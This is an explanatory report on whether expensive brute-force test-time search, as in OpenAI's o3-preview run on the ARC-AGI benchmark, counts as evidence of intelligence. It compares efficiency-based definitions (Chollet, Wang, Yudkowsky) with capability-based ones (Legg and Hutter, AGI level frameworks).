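# Whether expensive brute-force test-time search counts as evidence of intelligence

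## What test-time search is, and the 2024 result that started the dispute

Test-time search is a way to get better results from an AI system after training by having it produce many candidate answers to a problem and using some procedure to keep the promising ones. At large scale this can cost thousands of dollars per problem, and people disagree about whether success at that price is evidence of intelligence. The current form of this dispute dates from 20 December 2024, when OpenAI presented an experimental language model called o3. The same day, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, reported that o3 had scored 75.7% on the first of them in one configuration and 87.5% in another that used roughly 170 times as much computation. The best single entry in the benchmark's own competition that year had scored 55.5%.

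Scores have improved a lot since then. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a summer 2026 article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scores above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, at a negligible cost per task. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the third version, depending on the software around the model. The 2024 run matters less for its score than for starting the argument between the two sides.

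### How an ARC-AGI-1 task works

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the benchmark in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems that nobody could have prepared it for. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes the format. Each task has a few demonstration pairs, typically three, and one or more test inputs. A pair consists of an input grid and an output grid, each at most 30 cells by 30, and every cell holds one of ten values, usually shown to people as colours. One hidden rule turns each input into its output. The test-taker has to work out the rule from the demonstrations and build the output grid for each test input, with two attempts per input.

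ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives a toy example with three demonstrations. Each starts with a two-by-two grid that has one coloured cell, and in the output all four cells have that colour. The test input is a similar grid, but its coloured cell is a colour that none of the demonstrations used. A solver who has worked out the rule fills all four cells with the new colour. Copying an earlier output fails, and so does an answer with one wrong cell, because the grid has to match exactly. Real tasks follow the same pattern with far less obvious rules.

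Every task has its own logic, and none requires language or knowledge of the world beyond what Chollet calls Core Knowledge. This includes the idea of an object, simple topology, counting and small sums, which children acquire before about age four. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private evaluation tasks, and between them they solved every task. In a New York University study that Chollet and colleagues cite, ten online workers attempted each public evaluation task, and at least one of them found the solution for 99% of the tasks.

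The tasks fall into four sets. The public training set has 400 easy tasks meant to show the format, and the public evaluation set has 400 harder ones. Another 100 are fully private and are used only to test entrants' programs on a competition machine without internet access. Commercial models can't be tested there because they run on their makers' servers, so in mid-2024 ARC Prize added a "semi-private" set of 100 tasks for them. These are unpublished, but every test sends them to a company's servers, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they could leak. Chollet and colleagues also warn that the sets may differ in difficulty for humans, so a model's semi-private score can't safely be compared directly with the 97% and 98% from the private set.

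Machines did badly for years. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored zero on the public evaluation tasks. The winner of the first competition, also in 2020, solved 20% of the private set, and four years later the record was still only 33%. GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private set with direct prompting. The highest score on that set before o3 was 53.6%, by a system that the programmer Jeremy Berman entered.

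### Tokens, samples and brute force

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Companies generally charge by the token, so a token count gives a rough idea of both the amount of computation and the cost. Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer one problem, as opposed to the computation used to train it.

A model can use more computation at test time in several ways, such as writing a longer chain of reasoning before it answers or attempting the problem many times. Each complete, independent attempt is called a sample. Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so two samples on the same puzzle can follow different reasoning and reach different answers. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* that the value of running many samples depends on two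 separate quantities, coverage (the likelihood that at least one sample is correct) and the quality of the procedure that picks out the correct one.

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, divide the computing budget in the same way, between discovering candidates and scrutinising them. They note that budgets on frontier problems in mathematics and science had reached thousands of dollars or more per problem. In this report, search means producing many candidate answers or partial answers and keeping the promising ones. The checker is whatever distinguishes a right candidate from a wrong one. ARC tasks come with a partial checker, because anybody can try a proposed rule on the demonstration pairs and discard it if it fails to reproduce them.

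Brute force is search that succeeds mainly by trying many candidates, with little guidance on which to try. The program that won the 2020 competition is a clear example. It tried combinations of a fixed set of grid operations, such as rotations and reflections, until one fitted the demonstrations. The method works until the rules get complicated, because the number of possible programs multiplies with each added step. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 two-step programs and 100 million four-step programs.

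Search can be guided to varying degrees. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each task, ran them on the demonstration pairs, kept the ones that fitted best and asked the model to repair the most promising failures. This method scored 43% on the semi-private set, while GPT-4o scored 5% when asked directly. The method still tried a very large number of programs, but a trained model proposed them.

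Chollet and colleagues concluded from such cases that a system that searches can always score higher with more computation, so its score means little without the computing budget used to reach it. This bears directly on the o3 result. They estimated that Greenblatt's approach would reach 85% if it generated and tested about 100 million programs per task, at a cost of several million dollars for 100 tasks.

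### The o3-preview run

OpenAI's experimental model is now called o3-preview, to distinguish it from the o3 that the company released in April 2025. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that ARC Prize, at OpenAI's direction, ran the model on the 100 semi-private tasks and the 400 public evaluation tasks at two levels of test-time compute, 6 and 1,024 samples per task.

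| Task set | Samples per task | Score | Tokens, all tasks | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 1.3 |
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 13.8 |
| Public evaluation (400 tasks) | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | no figure |
| Public evaluation (400 tasks) | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | no figure |

Dividing total tokens by tasks and samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both semi-private runs, or something like 40,000 words. On that set, then, the two configurations made different numbers of attempts, but the attempts were about the same length on average. In the public runs, the same division gives about 46,000 tokens per sample in the smaller run and 23,000 in the larger. A semi-private task took about eleven times as long in the larger run, which used 170 times the tokens, so many of the samples must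 have run in parallel.

The extra computation roughly halved the failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5% on the semi-private set and from 17.2% to 8.5% on the public set. ARC Prize judged the public tasks that remained unsolved after 1,024 samples to be straightforward for people.

ARC Prize currently estimates the cost at $26 per task for the six-sample run and $4,560 per task for the 1,024-sample run. It has revised these figures since 2024 because OpenAI never set a price for this model. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task to solve the same kind of puzzle. Its public leaderboard capped spending at $10,000 per entry, so the six-sample run's 75.7% counted as first place, but the 1,024-sample run's 87.5% did not.

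ARC Prize tested o3-preview from outside, which is one limit on what anyone can infer from the run. ARC Prize could only speculate about how the model worked, including how it got from 1,024 samples to the submitted answers.

Another is that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, which would be about 300 of the 400 easy tasks. OpenAI gave no further details, and ARC Prize had no version without that training for comparison. The training was allowed, since those tasks exist for systems to learn from, and the semi-private tasks follow different rules. ARC Prize treats a gap of more than ten points between public and semi-private scores as a sign of overfitting, and the gaps here were about seven and four points. Still, the jump from GPT-4o's 5% reflects both a better model and practice on the format, in unknown proportions.

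The third is that outsiders cannot repeat the run. In *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), ARC Prize reported that OpenAI had confirmed the released o3 was a different model, without direct training on ARC tasks and without access to as much test-time compute. It scored 41% on the semi-private set at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it returned answers for only 37 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize left that result off the leaderboard. Because these all changed at once, we cannot tell whether the drop from 75.7% to 53% came from less compute, the lack of direct training on the puzzles or the model itself.

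### What ARC Prize concluded in December 2024

In ARC Prize's post, Chollet called the result a "genuine breakthrough" and a qualitative shift from earlier language models. In his account, an ordinary language model stores small programs absorbed from human writing, and a prompt fetches one for the model to apply. This works for tasks that resemble something in the training data but fails on new ones, which require combining known pieces into a new program. Chollet thought o3-preview did this combining at test time. Its "programs" were chains of reasoning in plain language, and he conjectured that the model searched through many of them, guided by a second model that judged how promising each one was. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, wrote on the day of the announcement that this description reminded him of a brute-force chess computer.

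Chollet rejected the idea that brute force alone explained the score, arguing that nobody could have got these results by giving GPT-4 more compute. That is slightly at odds with his own team's report, which showed search raising GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43% and estimated that far more search of the same kind would reach 85%. His claim is more defensible if it is about feasible budgets. The estimated cost of Greenblatt's method was several million dollars for 100 tasks, while o3-preview passed 85% for $456,000 at ARC Prize's current prices. The six-sample result supports him more directly, since six attempts per task already beat every earlier single entry, though each attempt may be long.

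However, the benchmark was also weakening, which is a reason not to read too much into any high score on it. Chollet's post reported that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could by then score 81% on the private set. Chollet and colleagues had also found that 49% of the private tasks were solved by at least one entry in the 2020 competition, and that all of those entries used some form of brute-force program search. This combined figure is more generous than a single system's score, but it means that brute-force search could solve about half of the private set from the beginning.

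Chollet also did not think that o3-preview was AGI (artificial general intelligence), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. He noted that the model still failed some very easy tasks. He also said early tests suggested it would struggle with ARC-AGI-2, perhaps scoring under 30% even with high compute, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. The released o3 later scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2. This is consistent with his prediction but doesn't test it, because the released o3 was a different model from o3-preview.

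ARC Prize also made efficiency a required part of every reported result from then on, with cost per task as a provisional measure.

### Two answers to the same result

On one view, a success like the 87.5% is poor evidence of intelligence, because intelligence lies in how little a solver needs. If a checker exists, enough attempts will produce a right answer to almost any problem, just as a machine can open a padlock by trying every combination without understanding locks. A person infers the rule from three examples and solves the puzzle for about $5. When a system needs 1,024 attempts and 57 million tokens for the same puzzle, its success mostly reflects its budget. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states: "True intelligence isn't just about solving problems, but solving them efficiently with minimal resources."

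The opposing view is that we should measure what a system can solve, and that the cost only reflects the hardware and prices of the time. Zhang and colleagues take a similar view when they describe test-time computation as eliciting intelligence that training has already put into a model. More attempts help only if the model can produce a correct one. Even a three-by-three output grid can be filled in a billion ways, so 1,024 blind guesses would almost never include the right answer. On this view, the success should be credited to whatever narrowed the possibilities enough for 1,024 attempts to suffice. Proponents also expect the objection about cost to weaken as prices fall. Chollet, despite his emphasis on efficiency, advised readers of the same post to plan for these capabilities to become competitive with human work "within a fairly short timeline".

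## Definitions that measure intelligence by efficiency

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), the paper that introduced the ARC puzzles, formally defines a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks, "with respect to priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". If two systems have the same prior knowledge and the same amount of practice, the one that gains more new skill is more intelligent. Chollet did not claim that this was the only valid definition, but he wanted one that researchers could act on.

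Chollet argued against judging AI systems by their skill at one task, such as chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it and could presumably learn other things. That reasoning fails for a chess program, because its programmers may have supplied the skill, or it may have played far more games than any human could. Developers can "buy" skill, as Chollet put it, with unlimited priors or unlimited training data. He did not mention increasing skill through computation at the moment of answering, which is what critics of the o3-preview result object to. Whether his definition covers this use of computation depends on the details of the formula.

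### The system and the program it writes

Chollet separates an intelligent system from the skill programs it produces, each of which handles a single task. In ARC, the intelligent system is an engine that analyzes a puzzle and writes a skill program to solve it. In a video game, the intelligent system is the training algorithm, and the skill program is the trained network that plays the game.

The interaction between a system and a task has two phases. In each of many training rounds, the task presents a situation, the system writes a skill program that responds to it, and the task returns a score and feedback that the system uses to update itself. In the evaluation phase, the last skill program responds to new situations without feedback or help from the system. The program's average result in this phase is its skill, which is distinct from the intelligence of the system that wrote it.

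AI companies use the names of these phases differently. If Chollet was right that o3-preview searched through many chains of reasoning for one that solved the puzzle, it used most of its test-time compute to find a skill program. In the 2019 scheme, that work belongs to the training phase, although OpenAI had finished training the model long before.

### The three quantities in the formula

The formula measures information by algorithmic complexity, written H, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object. Let S be the shortest skill program that reaches a chosen level of skill on the task. H(S | M) is the length of the shortest program that outputs S when it can read another object M, so it is small if M already contains most of S. Chollet expresses three quantities as fractions of H(S).

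Priors are the part of the solution that the system has before it starts:

(H(S) − H(S | initial system)) / H(S)

Only knowledge relevant to the task counts as a prior. Training a language model on a library of history books gives it almost no extra priors for a grid puzzle.

Chollet defines experience as the relevant new information a system receives during training. He adds up the number of bits by which each step's new data shorten the remaining description of S, then divides the total by H(S). Data that repeat what the system has already learned add nothing. If a fast learner learns everything it needs in the first ten steps and a slow learner needs 90 more, the extra steps count as experience only for the slow learner.

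Generalisation difficulty is the part of S that is still missing after combining the initial system with T, the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples:

H(S | T, initial system) / H(S)

Chollet's example uses points on a line, with −0.75 labelled false and 0.15 labelled true. One of the shortest rules that fits both is "true if above zero", but it gets the next point, −0.1, wrong, because that point is true. A longer program that stores the known points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. When the simplest rule that fits the examples also works on new cases, the difficulty is zero and the task requires no generalisation.

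A task then contributes this amount to the system's intelligence:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The value is a weight for how much the evaluator cares about the task. The full formula averages over all tasks in the chosen range. It weights each possible sequence of training examples by its probability, so a system that only sometimes learns the task scores lower than one that always does.

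### A worked example

Suppose the shortest adequate solution to a puzzle is 1,000 bits long, and two systems reach a skill of 0.8 on it. System A starts with 100 relevant bits, and System B starts with 600 because an engineer gave it a library of grid operations that suit this sort of puzzle. Both learn 200 bits from the demonstrations. Assume for simplicity that the shortest program fitting the demonstrations contains those 200 bits, and that the task has a value of 1.

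| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Bits present at the start | 100 | 600 |
| Bits learned from the demonstrations | 200 | 200 |
| Bits still missing | 700 | 200 |
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Experience | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Skill | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Score | 1.87 | 0.20 |

System A scores about nine times as high as system B for the same skill. System B's priors lower its score in two ways, since they increase the denominator and also leave less to generalise. If the difficulty were 0.2 for both systems, A would score 0.53 and B would score 0.20.

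The size of the gap means little, however. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that program lengths depend on the programming language, and that switching languages can add a large constant to all of them. The constant cancels when one length is subtracted from another, but not in the ratios Chollet uses. In Gurevich's example, a generalisation difficulty of 1/100 becomes almost 1 when each length grows by a million bits. If every length in the example above grows by 10,000 bits, system A scores 28.5 and system B 10.2, so A's score is still higher but less than three times B's. Gurevich adds that no computer program can calculate algorithmic complexity or even approximate it. He thought the mathematics could inspire Chollet's approach but not serve as its foundation. So nobody can compute the score of o3-preview or of a person, but the formula does show which resources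 would lower it.

### Computation is missing from the formula

The table doesn't record how much computation either system used. Suppose system A found its program by writing 1,024 candidates and testing each one on the demonstrations. A third system, C, with the same priors and demonstrations as A, would also score 1.87 if it wrote the right program at its first attempt.

Algorithmic complexity depends on the length of a program and not on how long it takes to run, so whatever a system could work out from information it already has does not count as experience. Testing a candidate on the three demonstration pairs therefore gives the system no new data. But if the system submits a candidate and a hidden test returns a verdict, the verdict is new information and adds to the system's experience.

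Chollet acknowledged that his formula considers only information efficiency, which he thought was the most useful angle for AI research at the time. He listed other kinds of efficiency that people might add, for example as a penalty term: time, energy, risk, the computation that a skill program uses when it runs, and the computation that the intelligent system uses to produce that program. He expected these to become relevant in specialised applications. He also noted that information efficiency is often a proxy for energy and risk efficiency. He did not say the same of computational efficiency, and a solver that uses search can be efficient with information but not with computation, because it can make up for having few examples by computing more.

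Chollet's formula does not count using less compute as efficiency, although the word naturally suggests it. Gurevich, for example, included the ability to use less compute when he explained what efficiency means in Chollet's definition.

A brute-force search that tries every possible program, shortest first, and stops at the first one that fits the examples scores zero on Chollet's 2019 formula, however much computing power it has. Chollet notes that such a system can do well only on tasks with zero generalisation difficulty. The formula's numerator is zero on those tasks, and the system fails all the others. A language model's samples are different because training has made the model more likely to produce some of the fitting programs than others, and the formula counts these learned tendencies as priors.

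The 87.5% run is therefore not penalized for using 5.7 billion tokens. It ranks above the 75.7% run because the same model, with the same priors and demonstrations, solved more tasks.

### Whether tuning on ARC data counts as priors

The run may still rate lower under the formula because of the data OpenAI trained the model on. Priors include everything in the system when it is first given a task, and o3-preview had practised on most of the public training set. In 2019 Chollet assumed that every test-taker would have the whole training set, and suggested that developers could use it to familiarise an algorithm with Core Knowledge. But the formula does not exempt permitted practice, so the training counts as priors to the extent that it shortened the solutions to the unseen puzzles.

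Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the model learned from the training set. If it learned only the format and ideas such as objects and symmetry, it gained roughly what a person already brings to the test. If it learned transformations that reappear in the semi-private tasks, it had considerably more prior knowledge than a person. Chollet did not expect practice on the training set to improve people's scores, although he noted that nobody had tested this. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* says that even the released o3 was likely exposed to the benchmark indirectly, because the benchmark is public.

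Later models may have had far more practice. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the third version of the benchmark, the ARC Prize Foundation describes how a developer could have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. With millions of such puzzles, the model would need little or no adaptation at test time. The foundation believes this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, either incidentally or on purpose. Its evidence is a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the digits 3 and 6 to green and magenta, the colours ARC uses for them, though the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The trace is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data, but it doesn't show how much of the model's score came from practice. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's competition, discusses the wider problem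 under the name "knowledge-dependent overfitting".

Under Chollet's 2019 formula, a model with extensive practice could solve a puzzle for a few cents and still score lower than o3-preview did at $4,560. Practice would have raised the model's priors and left it less to work out, while the formula does not penalize o3-preview's extra computation. A low price therefore doesn't prove efficiency in Chollet's sense, which depends on priors and practice rather than computation.

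### How ARC Prize brought cost in

ARC Prize added computation to the idea in stages. In June 2024, a day after its first competition opened, ARC Prize (2024) responded to complaints that entrants got only one graphics processor for up to 12 hours. It wrote that the main purpose of the limit was efficiency, because otherwise "intelligence could be built simply with a brute-force tree search", which is not how humans reason. The passage it quoted in support, from Chollet's 2019 paper, is about making good use of little experience and few priors, and doesn't mention computation.

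In *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, published during the same competition, ARC Prize claimed that without compute limits, a systematic search through combinations of grid operations would solve the benchmark, and that this wouldn't be very expensive for someone with a data centre, but it gave no calculation. The 2020 winner, which searched this way under tight limits, scored 17% on the semi-private set.

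When ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2 in March, it explained why it now reported cost with every score. It argued that intelligence depends on the efficiency with which a system's capabilities are "acquired and deployed". Adding "deployed" was the important change, because the 2019 definition covers only how a skill is acquired and does not penalize a system for using it wastefully. ARC Prize chose cost because it was the most direct way to compare people with machines. It also tried to make the new benchmark resistant to brute force by removing every task that an entry in the 2020 contest had solved.

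By 2026 the definition had moved back towards acquisition, describing AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as people do. *ARC-AGI-3* lists data, time, compute and risk as resources that an intelligent system would use sparingly, but it measures efficiency only by the number of actions a system takes in a game-like environment, a choice the foundation calls an "opinionated decision". Reasoning steps and retries inside the model don't count as actions, so a system could spend a thousand dollars on reasoning between two moves without changing its score, although ARC Prize plots the cost of each run alongside the score.

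### Definitions with limited computation built in

Other researchers made scarce computation part of the definition from the beginning, and they would value an expensive success quite differently from one another.

Pei Wang, an AI researcher, defines intelligence in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. By this he means that the system has finite processing power, must respond in real time and must accept tasks that nobody prepared it for. How much a run costs doesn't matter under this definition, but an exhaustive search with enough resources to try everything shows no intelligence. o3-preview's search was not exhaustive, since 1,024 attempts are very few compared with the number of possible grids. However, the testers fixed the number of attempts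 in advance and applied it to every puzzle, easy or hard, whereas a system adapting to scarce resources would have decided for itself which puzzles needed more. By Wang's definition, the run is therefore some evidence of intelligence, and it would be stronger evidence if the model had allocated its own attempts.

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian took a different approach in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). No real machine can always choose the best action, because working it out takes time. They therefore call an agent bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well, in its environment, as any other program that could run on the same machine. If only right answers count, the 1,024-sample configuration is better than the six-sample one on OpenAI's computers with a quarter of an hour per puzzle. But it is bounded-optimal only if no other program could have done better with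 the same resources, and the o3-preview test provides no evidence on that.

Russell and Subramanian also proposed a looser version, in which a program qualifies if it would match any rival when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor, however hard the problems get. A program that needs a machine 170 times faster can still qualify, provided that factor doesn't grow as the problems get harder. Blind search through combinations of grid operations doesn't qualify, because the computation it needs multiplies with each extra step. The score from a single expensive run isn't enough to distinguish these cases. That requires measuring how the computation needed per solution grows as the puzzles get harder.

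Psychologists and computer scientists have developed a related idea under the names computational rationality and resource rationality. Samuel Gershman, Eric Horvitz and Joshua Tenenbaum set it out in *Computational rationality* (2015), and Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths applied it to human thinking in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). On this approach, a good thinker chooses the way of thinking whose expected benefit most outweighs the time and computation it uses. Human shortcuts that look like errors can then be sensible, because the gain from more careful thought would not justify the extra effort.

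In the case of o3-preview, the larger run solved about 12 more of the 100 semi-private tasks than the smaller one and cost about $453,000 more at ARC Prize's current estimates, or roughly $38,000 for each additional puzzle. Spending that much makes no sense for a puzzle that a person will solve for $5, but it could make excellent sense for a problem whose solution is worth millions. Because this judgment depends on the value of the solution even when the computation is identical, it is a judgment about the decision to search and is little evidence of the system's ability.

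Eliezer Yudkowsky's definition penalises expensive search the most. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) he measures how small a target a process hits among all possible outcomes. Producing the one correct three-by-three grid out of a billion possible grids takes about 30 bits of optimisation. He then treats intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used, and requires it to work across many domains. A solver that needs 1,024 attempts achieves the same 30 bits as one that needs a single attempt of the same size, but is 1,024 times less efficient.

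The larger o3-preview run solved 1.16 times as many puzzles as the smaller one but used 170 times the tokens. If all puzzles count equally, this division makes the model nearly 150 times less intelligent in the larger run, even though the testers had changed only one setting. It is more reasonable to treat the ratio as a property of the run than of the system. A system has one such ratio for every budget, so an evaluator needs the whole curve to compare two systems fairly.

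### Which resource, and at what exchange rate

A single efficiency score requires deciding which resources count and how to weigh them against each other. Chollet made this decision without drawing attention to it when he expressed priors and experience in the same unit and added them together, so that a bit of built-in knowledge counts the same as a bit of practice. Computation isn't measured in that unit. To add the penalty for computation that he suggested, someone would have to choose its weight, and it is hard to see what fact about intelligence could determine the right one.

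Dollars allow a comparison between computing and human work because markets price both, but prices change for reasons that have nothing to do with the solver. ARC Prize put the cost of the six-sample run at $200 per task in March 2025 and now puts it at $26 because it uses a different price list. Under a dollar-based definition, the model would have become almost eight times as intelligent without any change to its answers or its tokens. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, uses a test from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap that applies here: a good definition should be exact but also stay close to what people already mean by the word. Chen's example of a failure is to define intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres.

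The human cost figures are also uncertain. ARC Prize's $17 per task for people is mostly attendance fees of $115 to $150, and it thinks the true figure is between $2 and $5. It lists the same $17 for two different human results on ARC-AGI-2, 60% for the average participant and 100% for the panel, where a task counts as solved if at least two people solved it. If $17 is the cost of one person's attempt, the panel's 100% cost several times as much. The panel's score resembles coverage, because it comes from many independent attempts at each puzzle. It is therefore inconsistent to object to a machine making a thousand attempts while treating the panel's score as the result of one.

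The objection doesn't apply when one solver uses less of every resource, because no exchange rate is needed. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people take about 30 seconds on average over an ARC-AGI-1 task, less than o3-preview took in either run. They also cost less and don't need hundreds of practice puzzles first. Chollet insisted that the comparison be between solvers of similar skill. This rules out the average participant, who scored 64.2% on the public evaluation tasks, below both o3-preview runs. But people who can solve nearly all the puzzles were more efficient than o3-preview in December 2024, whatever weights one gives to time, money and practice.

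The argument from cost no longer works against the newest models. A system that scores above 90% at a negligible cost per task is cheaper than a person, though it may have had far more practice on similar puzzles. Whether it is more efficient than a person depends on how one weighs money against practice.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that more evidence cannot be expected to settle disagreements of this kind, because the rival definitions measure different things. The preprint tests the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of definitions it examines, only the one based on performance supports the claim, and the one based on skill acquisition does not. A single author did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the result illustrates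 the problem more than it describes today's models. More usefully, the preprint suggests examining who wrote a criterion, who certifies the results and who gains from them. ARC Prize writes the definition, builds the benchmark and verifies the scores, which is a lot of control for one organisation. But it doesn't sell the systems it tests, while the companies that sell them charge for test-time compute by the token.

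## Definitions that measure intelligence by what a system can do

The 1,024-sample run fares much better under capability-based definitions, under which a system's intelligence depends only on the results it can reach. The most exact of these comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007) by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, AI researchers who later held senior posts at Google DeepMind. They compared psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and condensed what most of them shared into the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this statement into a formula.

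### Universal intelligence

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person, and an environment is whatever responds to those actions. At each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of the paper's examples, somebody tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads, keeping the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which is right half the time. If they are heavily biased, another guess may be right more often, and an intelligent player will notice this after some rounds and switch.

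The universal intelligence of an agent π, written Υ(π), is a sum over all environments μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π expects to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so success in simple environments counts for far more than success in complicated ones. Chollet's formula uses the same kind of complexity but applies it to solutions instead of environments.

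Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. One agent earns all the available reward in the 10-bit environment and none in the others. A second agent earns half the available reward in each of the two simpler environments and none in the 10-bit one.

| | 3 bits | 5 bits | 10 bits | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the environment | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.001 | |
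| Specialist's expected reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Generalist's expected reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.078 |

The generalist scores 80 times as high, although it does nothing perfectly. The real sum runs over infinitely many environments, and nobody can calculate it, because no program can calculate K.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but an intelligence test would mark that answer wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the definition as a conscientious effort but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter concede that the relative intelligence of two agents can depend on the programming language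 used to measure K. These objections concern how much each environment should count, and none of them would make the formula account for how much computation the agent uses.

### Why computation does not enter

In Legg and Hutter's formula, an agent is a function that takes everything that has happened so far and returns the next action. The formula doesn't specify how the agent chooses that action or limit how long it takes. On this view, o3-preview with six samples and o3-preview with 1,024 samples are two different agents, and the one that solves more puzzles ranks higher, regardless of the 5.7 billion tokens the larger run used.

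The formula does account for how quickly an agent learns from data. Legg and Hutter remark that solving a problem in the very long run may need little intelligence, because an agent could simply try a vast number of solutions until one worked. This resembles the complaint against o3-preview, but their formula penalises only the attempts an agent submits to the environment. If a puzzle gives less reward after every wrong answer, an agent that submits 1,024 answers in turn will collect little, while one that drafts 1,024 answers privately and submits only one loses nothing, even though the computation could be identical. Treating the two differently makes some sense, since a wrong move in the world has consequences and a discarded draft does not, but it means that most test-time search does not lower an agent's score.

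Legg and Hutter considered adding a resource limit to their definition of intelligence and rejected it as "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited computation is an unavoidable part of reality, the limit is superfluous, because every agent that does well has done so within the limits of reality. If it isn't unavoidable, the limit is wrong. They argue that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to say that the resulting machines were not intelligent. They add that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not count as more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller.

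The rat example is a good argument against Yudkowsky's proposal to divide achievement by the resources used. It works less well against the more modest claim that success with enormous resources is weaker evidence of ability than the same success without them. Psychologists do limit one resource, time, in many parts of the tests they give people. Legg and Hutter call getting the most intelligence per unit of computation a key goal of AI research, but they treat that ratio as a separate quantity, "efficiency of intelligence".

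### AIXI, the ideal agent

AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, has the highest possible score. To choose an action, it considers every computable environment, weights each one by its simplicity and by how well it fits what has happened so far, works through every possible future in it, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. With two possible actions and two possible responses per turn, looking 20 turns ahead means checking about a trillion futures in each environment, and there are infinitely many environments. No computer could run AIXI, or even approximate it in a demanding setting, and Legg and Hutter use it only as an upper bound.

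Legg and Hutter's definition rewards only results, so the most intelligent agent under it is an exhaustive search with unlimited computation, which gets the best results because it overlooks no possibility. Chollet's formula rewards generalisation, and it gives a score of zero to a similar method, a search through all programs from the shortest upwards.

Under their definition, a real machine that used its computing budget to try everything would score lower than one with the same budget and better guesses about where to look. It would have to stop before getting past the simplest possibilities. The useful part of the claim that resource limits are superfluous is that, in practice, a high score across many environments already requires something better than brute force, even if the definition doesn't mention those limits.

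### Definitions of AGI without a price limit

Several accounts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) also judge systems by their performance, regardless of how much their answers cost. Aguilera Briones summarises two prominent ones. *Levels of AGI*, from Google DeepMind, grades systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. It placed the leading language models of its time at the first level, "Emerging AGI", and judged that no public system had reached "Competent AGI". The other, by 33 researchers, defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult and measures this with tests based on a psychological theory of human abilities. The researchers found a "jagged" profile, strong where a task depends on knowledge and very weak in areas such as storing long-term memories.

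A survey of experts that Aguilera Briones also cites does include price in its definition of high-level machine intelligence, which is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer put its arrival at 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. A machine that solved every puzzle at $4,560 each could meet a definition based only on performance but fail this one. The survey's definition suits a question about employment, because an employer has no reason to replace a worker who solves a puzzle for $5 with a machine that does it for $4,560.

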